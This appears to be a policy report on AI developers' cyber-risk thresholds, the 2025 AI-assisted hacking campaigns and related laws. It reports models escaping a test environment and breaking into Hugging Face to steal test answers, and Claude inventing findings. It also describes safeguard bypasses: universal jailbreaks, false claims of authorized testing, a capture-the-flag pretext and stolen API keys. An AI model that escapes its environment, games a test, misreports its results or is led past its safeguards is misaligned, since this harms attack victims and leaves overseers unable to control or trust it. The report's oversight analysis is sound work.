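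The access checks were fairly light. Any logged-in user got the model's full cyber abilities by default, but frequent users of the high-risk ones had to verify their identity to keep them. They did this through a pilot program that OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced on launch day. The program covers work such as authorized break-in tests and malware analysis, but members can still lose access if they keep asking for clearly harmful help. OpenAI initially withheld the model from its API, which other companies use to build products on its models, and committed $10 million in API credits to defensive work.

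These safeguards had known weaknesses. In tests with earlier models, outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the monitor and found six that worked on every test request. AISI developed one in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, its jailbreak got prohibited answers to 78% of the requests OpenAI supplied. OpenAI planned to fix the gaps its testers had found but did not consider them serious enough to delay the launch.

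OpenAI argued that universal jailbreaks would be hard to discover and that monitoring would still catch the people who used them. AISI's result is strong evidence against the first claim, at least for skilled attackers. It also weakens the second, because the testers were defeating the same monitor whose flags lead to account reviews. The second claim is still partly plausible, since an attacker who needs dozens of tries could be flagged on any of them.

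### The complaint about missing safeguards

Within days of the launch, the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI had classified the model as High for cybersecurity but had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that the framework lists for large-scale internal use. The group also alleged a violation of SB 53, which requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law with*).

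OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" that the framework was ambiguous and might seem to require these safeguards for every High cyber model. It said it had meant them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. It told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability in indirect tests, that its own experts agreed, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

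The framework's column of safeguards requires protection against misalignment and does not make this conditional on long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading has some support in the column that explains the risk, which says that a hacking model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and the plain text supports his view.

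Even if OpenAI's reading is right, OpenAI had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it admitted that it had no robust test for this. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI therefore could not prove the ability was absent. OpenAI had added safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out High cyber abilities, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy. It also wrote in the model's card that the cyber range results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", although they do not show that the model could run a real operation alone.

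OpenAI could have complied more simply by arguing in a formal safeguards report that the model can't act autonomously. The framework accepts this as one argument against misalignment risk, as long as tests of long-range autonomy support it. Without robust tests, the argument would have been weak, and OpenAI avoided having to make it by deciding that the requirement did not apply.

OpenAI did have some protection, since it had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, and it saw signs that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency toward misalignment. But the monitor reviewed actions only after they happened, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would not have been adequate for the formal report.

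Nobody outside the company settled the matter before the launch. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that, according to the Midas Project, no independent body exists to do so, and notes that SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It is therefore doubtful that the High threshold was fully binding. It led OpenAI to restrict misuse by customers on the basis of uncertainty alone, but when OpenAI was not ready to meet a second requirement, it reinterpreted that requirement and released the model.

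In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that the models had apparently worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that this was plainly long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now.

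Several experts also thought the models had reached Critical. Johnston agreed but noted that the phrase about exploits "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the flaws the models had used were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for an upcoming model, Astra. Later that month, it acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It now required monitoring for all such runs with models at least as capable as Sol. Reviewers were expected to pause the activity if they could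 not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. OpenAI had said in February that it would clarify the disputed wording in a future version of the framework, and in August it was still promising a revision.

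## Cyber thresholds at Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and other developers

Most other developers published their first safety frameworks after the Seoul AI summit of May 2024. Several set cyber thresholds while Anthropic still had none. Meta's framework is the most detailed, and in July 2026 it affected how the company released a model.

### What companies agreed to at Seoul

Companies that signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would explain when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it, and how the company would stay below that threshold. Companies would set the thresholds themselves, with advice from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate.

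The deadline seems to have prompted some developers to publish. METR compared three policies in August 2024 and twelve in December 2025. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, about a week before the Paris summit. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary from that week, predicted that several more frameworks would follow within days from companies that wanted to appear to be keeping their Seoul promises.

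Zhipu, now Z.ai, also signed at Seoul, but METR's list of twelve includes no Chinese developer. Z.ai still delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in 2026 for security reasons.

### Meta's first framework

Meta (2025) began with the disasters it wanted to prevent and worked back to the abilities that could cause them. It named three cyber outcomes:

- an automated attack that takes over a large company's network, even though the network is fully patched and follows best practice;
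- automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them;
- widespread economic damage from automated scams, such as those in which a criminal spends weeks befriending a victim.

A model counted as High if it gave significant help with one of these scenarios but did not make it possible. Meta would then keep the model inside the company, limit access to a core research team, and add safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate. A model counted as Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario would not happen without that particular model. If Meta could not reduce that risk, it would stop development.

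These rules mattered especially for open-weight models, which Meta had long released and intended to keep releasing. Meta's examples of safeguards included filtering misuse and blocking users in certain places, which work only while Meta runs the model. Refusal training carries over to a downloaded copy, but users can remove it. A High rating would therefore have nearly ruled out an open-weight release, though Meta could still have offered the model through its own products. The commentary interpreted the policy in much the same way.

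It also objected that the cyber threshold "seems very high", and that Meta could easily avoid ever having to stop development. Meta could propose a narrower release, or add safeguards so heavy that the model became safe but much less useful. The first objection is strongest for the Critical level, because the High level required only "significant uplift", which a model could reach long before it could take over a well-defended network. But Meta gave no figure for "significant", because it thought the science of testing was too weak to support one.

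### The 2026 rewrite

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the first version on 7 April 2026. Meta called the new version "more rigorous" in its announcement, but the changes it listed look less strict at first glance. At the Critical level, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and at High, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations".

The change to High is smaller than these labels suggest. Meta already planned in 2025 to reduce the risk of High models to moderate, presumably so that it could release them, and it still has to do this before deployment.

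Meta also made the cyber thresholds easier to reach. A model now needs only to "substantially contribute" to an attack, which Meta defines as being a material factor in it. The target needs only typical security for its kind, not the best available. Meta also compares the cost of an attack with what would be possible without frontier AI, so a competitor's release should no longer make a dangerous Meta model look harmless. However, Meta's definition of an uplift study still reflects the old approach, because it gives the comparison group access to existing AI models.

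The new wording is narrower in one respect, because the first two outcomes now require large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss", an amount Meta does not define.

The biggest improvement is a set of numerical tests for the first two outcomes. Meta starts with simple capture-the-flag challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and holds back the planned release until it has run harder tests. Meta deliberately made this first threshold easy to reach. If every challenge were equally hard, a model that succeeded on only 13% of its attempts would solve about 75% of the challenges at least once in ten tries.

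The harder tests use realistic targets. For example, a model is rated High if it completes one attack on a simulated corporate network within ten attempts without setting off an alarm, or if it produces a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software. Meta describes the standard as "reliable and consistent success", which is inconsistent with the first example, where one success in ten attempts is enough.

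For biology, Meta gives figures for a model's safeguards but, unlike for cyber, not for its capabilities. In one example, a model has to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of dangerous questions, and at least 40% when testers try to jailbreak it. This fits the earlier evidence that hacking ability is easier to score than the ability to help make a biological weapon.

### Muse Spark 1.1 reaches the threshold

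Meta launched the first model in its Muse Spark series in April 2026. Without safeguards, its chemical and biological risk was already High. It was weaker at hacking, and Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that it could not yet carry out a whole attack.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, published on 9 July 2026, describes a large improvement. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded. In CyberGym, a model must reproduce known flaws in real open-source software. In CyScenarioBench, it must carry out an attack across several machines.

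| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 65.4% | 92.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 43.5% | 59.0% | 78.8% | 81.8% |
| CyScenarioBench | 0% | 0.5% | 16.6% | 26.0% |

The comparison with other companies' models is approximate.

Muse Spark 1.1 completed one of the ten CyScenarioBench attacks, succeeding once in 20 attempts. If Meta had run only ten of those attempts, it would have had an even chance of seeing the success. The model was therefore close to Meta's example of a High result, provided it set off no alarms. It also gained a first foothold in six scenarios, compared with three for its predecessor. It was still poor at writing exploits for known flaws, succeeding on 5 out of 869 in a test with a two-hour limit, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 216.

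Meta decided it could not rule out a High cyber rating for one of its models. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added further defenses around it, and set up ways to deter persistent misuse and study users' behavior over time. It then judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower and offered the model to outside developers through an API.

On Meta's private test, universal jailbreaks got harmful answers from Muse Spark 1.1, with its safeguards in place, 2.8% of the time. They worked on three competitors' models between 32% and 42% of the time. Meta wrote the test, which may have favored its own model, although it also developed the jailbreaks against early versions of that model. The safeguards also affected legitimate users, as Muse Spark 1.1 refused 5.7% of harmless security questions, while the competitors refused at most 2.2%. Meta said it was working to reduce these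 mistaken refusals and acknowledged that jailbreaks remained unsolved.

This is the clearest case outside OpenAI of a cyber threshold affecting a release, but the effect was modest. Customers got a model with more safeguards, and Meta reported no delay. Meta might have added some of these protections anyway, since it was opening the model to outside developers for the first time. The threshold did require Meta to satisfy itself that the protections worked before release.

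### Open weights test the rule harder

On 15 October 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises it as an 816-billion-parameter model that can run on high-end desktop computers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2, the successor to the model that Meta could not clear without safeguards in July. Meta also provided support for training the model further.

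When Meta releases a model's weights instead of offering access through an API, its framework requires staff to test what the model can do after further training and to assume that attackers will retrain it to remove its safeguards. The same model can therefore be rated High as a download and Moderate in a chat app. Once the weights are released, Meta also can't study users' behavior or deter persistent misuse, two protections it relied on in July.

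To release version 1.2 under its own rules, Meta had to conclude that the model was not High even after such training, or that the model's safeguards would survive an attempt to remove them. Either conclusion needs much stronger evidence than the API release did. The framework requires Meta to publish its reasoning in a report for each frontier release, and outsiders would need that report to judge whether the threshold had constrained the company.

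Meta also had political and commercial reasons to favor openness. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, released an essay in August alongside a family of open models for laptops, criticizing American "restrictions" that he thought helped foreign competitors. But when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would release the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

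### The other developers

The table combines the Frontier Model Forum's record of its members' thresholds in January 2026 with METR's comparison from December 2025. Meta's entry comes from its April 2026 framework. The last column uses the five-step scale, on which only step 5 is binding.

| Developer | Date of wording | Cyber threshold | Response | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | April 2026 | High: the model could "substantially contribute" to a severe attack, a damaging zero-day exploit or large-scale fraud | Hold back the model until safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" | 5 |
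| Microsoft | January 2026 | High: "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill in "highly disruptive or destructive" attacks | Use the rating to decide on safeguards and release; halt release or development under stated conditions | 5, with much discretion |
| Amazon | January 2026 | "Material uplift" that lets a moderately skilled attacker find "new, high-value vulnerabilities" and automate their exploitation | Apply "appropriate safeguards"; halt release under stated conditions | 5, with much discretion |
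| xAI | December 2025 | Cyber weapons come under "malicious use", which has numerical thresholds | Measures that xAI "may utilize"; halt release under stated conditions | 4 or 5 |
| G42, United Arab Emirates | December 2025 | The model "could facilitate cybersecurity threats" | "Strict, proactive measures"; halt release or development under stated conditions | 5, with much discretion |
| Magic, a US company that builds coding models | December 2025 | Illustrative levels of ability in "cyberoffense" | "Strong mitigations"; halt development under stated conditions | 5, with much discretion |

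Nvidia and the Canadian company Cohere also cover cyber misuse, but METR found no capability thresholds in their policies.

Microsoft's High level includes "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains" and "developing complex malware" as examples. Anthropic had used the same two phrases in its October 2024 entry on cyber operations, but promised to keep studying these capabilities instead of assigning them a rating. Anthropic therefore already had wording that another company was willing to use as a threshold.

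The boundaries between Microsoft's levels are less clear. A model is Critical if it gives an unskilled person meaningful help to find and exploit "major vulnerabilities", which could be easier than carrying out the highly destructive attacks required for High. Microsoft's staff would have to decide which description best fits a model.

Amazon measures uplift against publicly available research and tools, which on a natural reading include open-weight models, so its threshold can rise as these improve, even if the wording stays the same. G42's threshold is very low as written, because almost any competent coding model "could facilitate" some cyberattack. G42 must therefore either restrict nearly everything or interpret the phrase much more narrowly than it is written.

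### Whether these thresholds were too high to matter

In 2025, Meta said the catastrophic outcomes in its framework did not reflect what its models could do at the time. A company in that position gives up little by announcing a strict threshold. The threshold starts to matter when the company has a model that might cross it and customers waiting for that model.

Meta reached that point 17 months after its first framework and three months after it loosened the wording. Muse Spark 1.1 clearly fell short of the 2025 Critical level, since it could rarely finish an attack even in a simulation. It might have counted as High under the old test of "significant uplift", but that test gave Meta more room to decide that it didn't. The suspicion that the thresholds would never bind was therefore wrong about Meta's revised policy, though it may have been right about parts of the original. There is no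 comparable case for judging Microsoft, Amazon or xAI.

Companies that wrote their frameworks later could set cyber thresholds more easily than Anthropic because they promised less. Anthropic's policy tied each threshold to a demanding set of safeguards, and in 2024 the company said it did not know which safeguards hacking capabilities would require. Amazon avoided that problem by promising "appropriate" safeguards and leaving the choice for later. This commitment is weaker than Anthropic's rule on biological weapons, but it still requires Amazon to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

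Anthropic could have borrowed this approach. Meta's framework had been public for eight weeks when Anthropic revised its own policy in March 2025 and left the cyber entry unchanged. By the summer of 2026, Meta's cyber threshold had required it to justify releasing Muse Spark 1.1, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to Claude Opus 4.8, which was much better than Muse Spark at completing attacks.

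## The AI-run intrusions of 2025 and how developers responded

Developers can set cyber thresholds using evidence from tests and from investigations of how attackers use their models. In 2024, those investigations gave them little cause for alarm, but in 2025 Anthropic reported two campaigns in which Claude had done much of the hacking.

### What developers saw in 2024

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published findings on five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly looked up public information, translated text and got help with simple code. OpenAI closed their accounts and concluded that GPT-4 gave attackers only slightly more than they could get from tools without AI. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes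 AI as "another productivity tool" for attackers. Microsoft also promised to notify other AI companies when it found attackers using their services.

OpenAI published *Influence and cyber operations* in October 2024, after disrupting more than 20 hacking and online deception operations that year. One of the groups, CyberAv3ngers, had suspected ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and a record of attacking water systems. It mostly asked ChatGPT questions it could have typed into a search engine. OpenAI found no "meaningful breakthroughs" in attackers' ability to create new malware, which it said fit its assessment of GPT-4o under the Preparedness Framework.

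Anthropic published its entry on cyber operations in the same month, so the known cases of misuse gave it little reason to hurry. But a developer sees only the misuse it detects on its own service. OpenAI and Microsoft were also looking mainly for new abilities. An attacker who does familiar work five times as fast has no new ability, though OpenAI's 2023 scale would have rated that kind of speedup Medium.

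### The extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, which can run commands as well as write them. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

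Claude helped at every stage, from finding targets to sorting the stolen files. It also chose which data to take and estimated how much each victim could afford to pay, which a criminal would normally do. The criminal chose to threaten to publish the data rather than lock the victims' computers, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The criminal got Claude's help by claiming to be an authorized security tester.

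Anthropic concluded that one person with AI could now have the impact of a criminal team. It banned the accounts involved, began building a classifier for this kind of activity, added another detection method and shared technical details with partners.

Anthropic later said it had discovered the campaign in June 2025. If so, the company already knew about the campaign when it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August with reduced cyber testing.

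### The espionage campaign

Anthropic detected a more automated campaign in mid-September and disclosed it on 13 November. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

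According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from studying a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimated that each campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

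The attackers split the operation into tasks that looked legitimate on their own and told Claude it was helping a security company test its defenses. This deception let them launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities.

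Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic saw as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The case partly supports the argument that developers can notice misuse and stop it. Anthropic did so, but only after the group had broken into several organizations.

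### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% covers the tactical work, whereas its figure of 10 to 20% for the human share measures "total effort". Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the system.

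As a hypothetical example, suppose people need 500 hours to build the software. Each target then takes 100 hours of work, of which Claude does 85.

| Number of targets | Hours of human work | Hours of work by Claude | Claude's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 515 | 85 | 14% |
| 30 | 950 | 2,550 | 73% |
| 300 | 5,000 | 25,500 | 84% |

The human work of building the software matters less as the number of targets grows. An attacker who can get the software ready-made avoids that work, so Claude would do 85% of the work even on the first target. By September 2026, anyone could download tools that did much the same job as the group's software, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

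Klein estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. He agreed that it was not fully automatic and said it still needed a human operator.

### Why security researchers were skeptical

The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collects many of the objections. The most common was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as web addresses and file fingerprints, that other organizations can use to check whether the same attacker has broken in. It also had not named the attackers' tools. A security specialist known as djnn complained that readers could verify very little of the report.

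Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, and how often people had to step in.

Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives or its account of the attackers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". Meta had a commercial interest in open models, as Anthropic did in closed ones. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could have built something in-house. She suggested they wanted people to notice.

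Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. He based the attribution to China partly on similarities to earlier state-sponsored groups and on the choice of targets. The attackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said he could not disclose all the evidence.

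Private sharing may have helped some defenders, but it did not let the public check Anthropic's figures, which came from its own records. Anthropic also made at least one significant mistake in its announcement, originally writing that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Some press coverage was also inaccurate. CyberScoop's article opened by saying that Anthropic had reported breaches of at least 30 organizations, when Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a handful of breaches.

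The criticism that the attackers used ordinary tools matters for judging how severe the attacks were, since good existing defenses might have stopped them. It is a less convincing reason to think Claude made little difference. If the tools are free and a model replaces most of a ten-person team, the supply of skilled people limits the number of attacks less than before. OpenAI's High threshold covers models that remove this sort of bottleneck, whether or not the techniques are new.

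### OpenAI and Google saw less dramatic misuse

A month before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gave a much more reassuring account. It reported that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods, and that OpenAI had found no evidence that its models gave them new offensive abilities. The models refused openly malicious requests, so attackers asked for pieces of code that looked harmless and probably assembled them elsewhere.

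The two companies may have had different attackers on their services, but they were also measuring different things. OpenAI was still asking whether its models gave attackers anything they could not get from public sources. The espionage campaign might not have counted as new by that test either, because it relied on well-known tools. Anthropic emphasized how much of the work Claude had done and how quickly. A developer that looks only for new abilities could therefore miss a large drop in the labor and time an attack takes.

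Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published on 5 November, reports that some attackers had begun to use malware that queries a language model while it runs. Google listed five malicious programs with new AI features, three of which it had seen in real operations. APT28, a Russian state group, had used one of them against Ukraine. In 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI had described the same group, under the name Forest Blizzard, as only exploring the technology.

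APT28's malware got its instructions from Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, through Hugging Face, so Google could not have prevented this by restricting Gemini. Another piece of malware used Gemini to rewrite its own code and avoid detection, but it was experimental and could not yet break into a network.

Google also gave an example of the dual-use problem. Gemini refused to help an attacker find weaknesses in a computer the attacker had already broken into, but it provided useful information when the attacker pretended to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition. Google responded by strengthening both its classifiers and the model.

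Google still considered AI-enabled malware at an early stage. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' gains in late 2025 as productivity improvements. Anthropic's espionage case was therefore unusual at the time, and the other developers' reports only partly support Anthropic's claim that the case probably reflected a pattern across frontier models.

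### What developers changed

Developers responded mainly by improving how they found and stopped individual attackers.

| Measure | What developers did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disabled accounts or projects that they linked to attackers | Attackers can open new accounts, steal access or switch to another model |
| Classifiers | Anthropic started a classifier for the August type of attack and improved its cyber classifiers after the espionage campaign; Google strengthened its own | Many requests from attackers look like legitimate security work |
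| Monitoring | Anthropic began developing earlier detection of autonomous attacks and better ways to investigate large operations | A developer can monitor only its own service |
| Sharing intelligence | Anthropic and OpenAI gave technical indicators to partners; Anthropic also notified authorities and victims | Defenders outside these private arrangements may learn too little to act |

Some of these measures were already routine, as OpenAI and Microsoft had been banning state-linked attackers since at least early 2024. Anthropic changed more, building new detection systems in response to particular campaigns. It introduced its probes for detecting cyber misuse in February 2026, but cited the growing abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 as the reason, so the incidents may explain the probes only in part.

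The espionage case also drew the attention of Congress. Three leaders of the House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic and Google to testify at a hearing on 17 December (*Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). Axios reports that Logan Graham, who led Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, asked for quick, secure ways for companies to share new threats with the government and with each other. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, called for more security standards for building and using AI. Neither request would have obliged a developer to hold back a model.

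### Misuse after the new defenses

The methods spread despite the new defenses. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report found that every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state spies to lone individuals, had adopted the approach of the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they do not show how common such attacks were.

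One Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organizations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. The operators used AI to replace their malware whenever security products detected it. In another case, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic found that AI agents had done almost all the work in part of that operation.

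Attackers had also gotten around account bans by stealing API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model, and running their attacks at the customer's expense. One activist hacker operated for a month entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic could block a stolen key, but first it had to distinguish the attacker's activity from the owner's.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, which had extra safeguards against cyber misuse. All the attacks it described used its less powerful Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This suggests that stronger safeguards may work, but Anthropic could count only the misuse it had discovered, and it had restricted access to Mythos Preview.

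This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the cases, which answered part of the criticism from the previous November. Attackers' use of cheap open models in the fall of 2026 was independent evidence that AI-assisted hacking had spread, but it did not confirm the figures for the espionage campaign.

### The dates do not fit a policy response

Most of the important changes to developers' frameworks either came before the 2025 campaigns became public or loosened the frameworks, so the campaigns do not appear to have led developers to tighten them.

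| Date | Event | Effect on written cyber thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI rewrites its Preparedness Framework | High and Critical remain binding, with new definitions |
| August 2025 | Anthropic discloses the extortion campaign | None |
| September 2025 | Anthropic detects the espionage campaign; Google DeepMind publishes version 3.0 of its framework | Google merges its two cyber levels |
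| November 2025 | Anthropic discloses the espionage campaign | None |
| December 2025 | OpenAI starts planning as though each new model could reach High | None |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy | Anthropic removes cyber operations |
| April 2026 | Google and Meta publish new versions | Google keeps its cyber definition; Meta makes its thresholds easier to reach |

OpenAI rewrote its framework before either disclosure. Google DeepMind published its third version before the November report and only a few weeks after the August one, so it was probably not a direct response to the August report. The merger removed Google's separate level for low-cost, largely automated attacks in the same month that Anthropic detected a largely automated espionage campaign.

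The espionage case could have influenced OpenAI's December notice, which came soon after the report on it, but the rapid rise in the test scores of OpenAI's own models would explain the notice on its own. Meta's threshold, rewritten in April 2026, is the one the incidents most likely helped to tighten. However, the only evidence for a connection is the timing, and Meta was also preparing to release a new series of models.

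Anthropic had studied the attacks more closely than anyone else. It wrote in November that the campaign was informing its "cyber harm policy frameworks", which might have meant its rules for users or its internal guidance on enforcement. The campaign did not lead to a binding threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic removed cyber operations from that policy three months later.

The wording of the old policy partly explains this. Anthropic's entry covered sophisticated and "destructive" attacks, whereas the espionage group stole information. Neither 2025 campaign was close to catastrophic in scale, so Anthropic could treat both as serious crimes without revising its view of its models' cyber abilities.

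In its November report, Anthropic again said it released such models because they help defenders, and added that its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyze the campaign. Helping defenders was a reason to give them access, but it did not justify going without a threshold.

The incidents quickly led to specific changes in daily practice at Anthropic and contributed to smaller improvements at Google. No developer's published cyber threshold can be confidently traced to them. A cyber version of Google's Tracked Capability Level, which covers serious but less than catastrophic harm, might have turned the lessons of 2025 into a binding rule.

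## New laws cover cyber offense while Anthropic's voluntary policy drops it

The attacks of 2025 barely changed developers' voluntary frameworks, but in the same period two sets of rules made large developers write down how they handle cyber offense. The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate compliance document that covers hacking. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

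### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code gives them one voluntary way to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Meta, among the signatories as of December 2025. Signatories must maintain a safety and security framework and send every update to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers.

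Cyber offense is one of the code's four main risks. Under the example framework that METR (2025) wrote for the code, a developer might have to sort its models into capability tiers for each risk, set out the safeguards required at each tier, explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and estimate when its models may reach the higher tiers.

SB 53 applies in full to developers that use extremely large amounts of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report publicly on each model they release. The risks include cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. That wording might exclude an operation like the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people approved the major steps. The state's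 attorney general enforces the law.

Neither set of rules specifies how good at hacking a model must be before its developer has to add safeguards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those that matched what companies already do fared better. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts the state's law with an earlier bill that would have required annual outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. SB 53 requires no such audits and gives developers 15 days to report an incident.

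### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

The framework covers cyber offense, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic said the framework sorts models into tiers for these risks, describes the company's approach to safeguards, and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic uses the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. The RSP remains the company's voluntary policy, and Anthropic said it would reflect the company's view of best practice even where that goes beyond the law.

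Although the RSP had no cyber threshold in 2026, Anthropic had cyber tiers elsewhere. What those tiers require is less clear, because the announcement gives neither their boundaries nor the accompanying safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers an attack's novelty and persistence and how much of it the model automates, but does not explicitly link the tiers to thresholds.

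California can enforce very little if the tiers in Anthropic's compliance framework only describe what a model can do. If the tiers also require safeguards, Anthropic must apply those safeguards by law, and the framework contains a firmer cyber rule than the RSP ever did.

Anthropic has also changed the tiers. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines the framework's changelog, which lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Version 1.1 revised the tiers for all four risk categories in March 2026. Anthropic withdrew the first three versions from the portal where it had published them, so readers cannot check its description of the changes against the texts.

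SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework, but not a list of everything that changed. Zhu argues that the law should require such a list. Zhu studied twelve revisions to safety frameworks and found that the developers' own accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. Three quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment.

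### OpenAI's compliance framework

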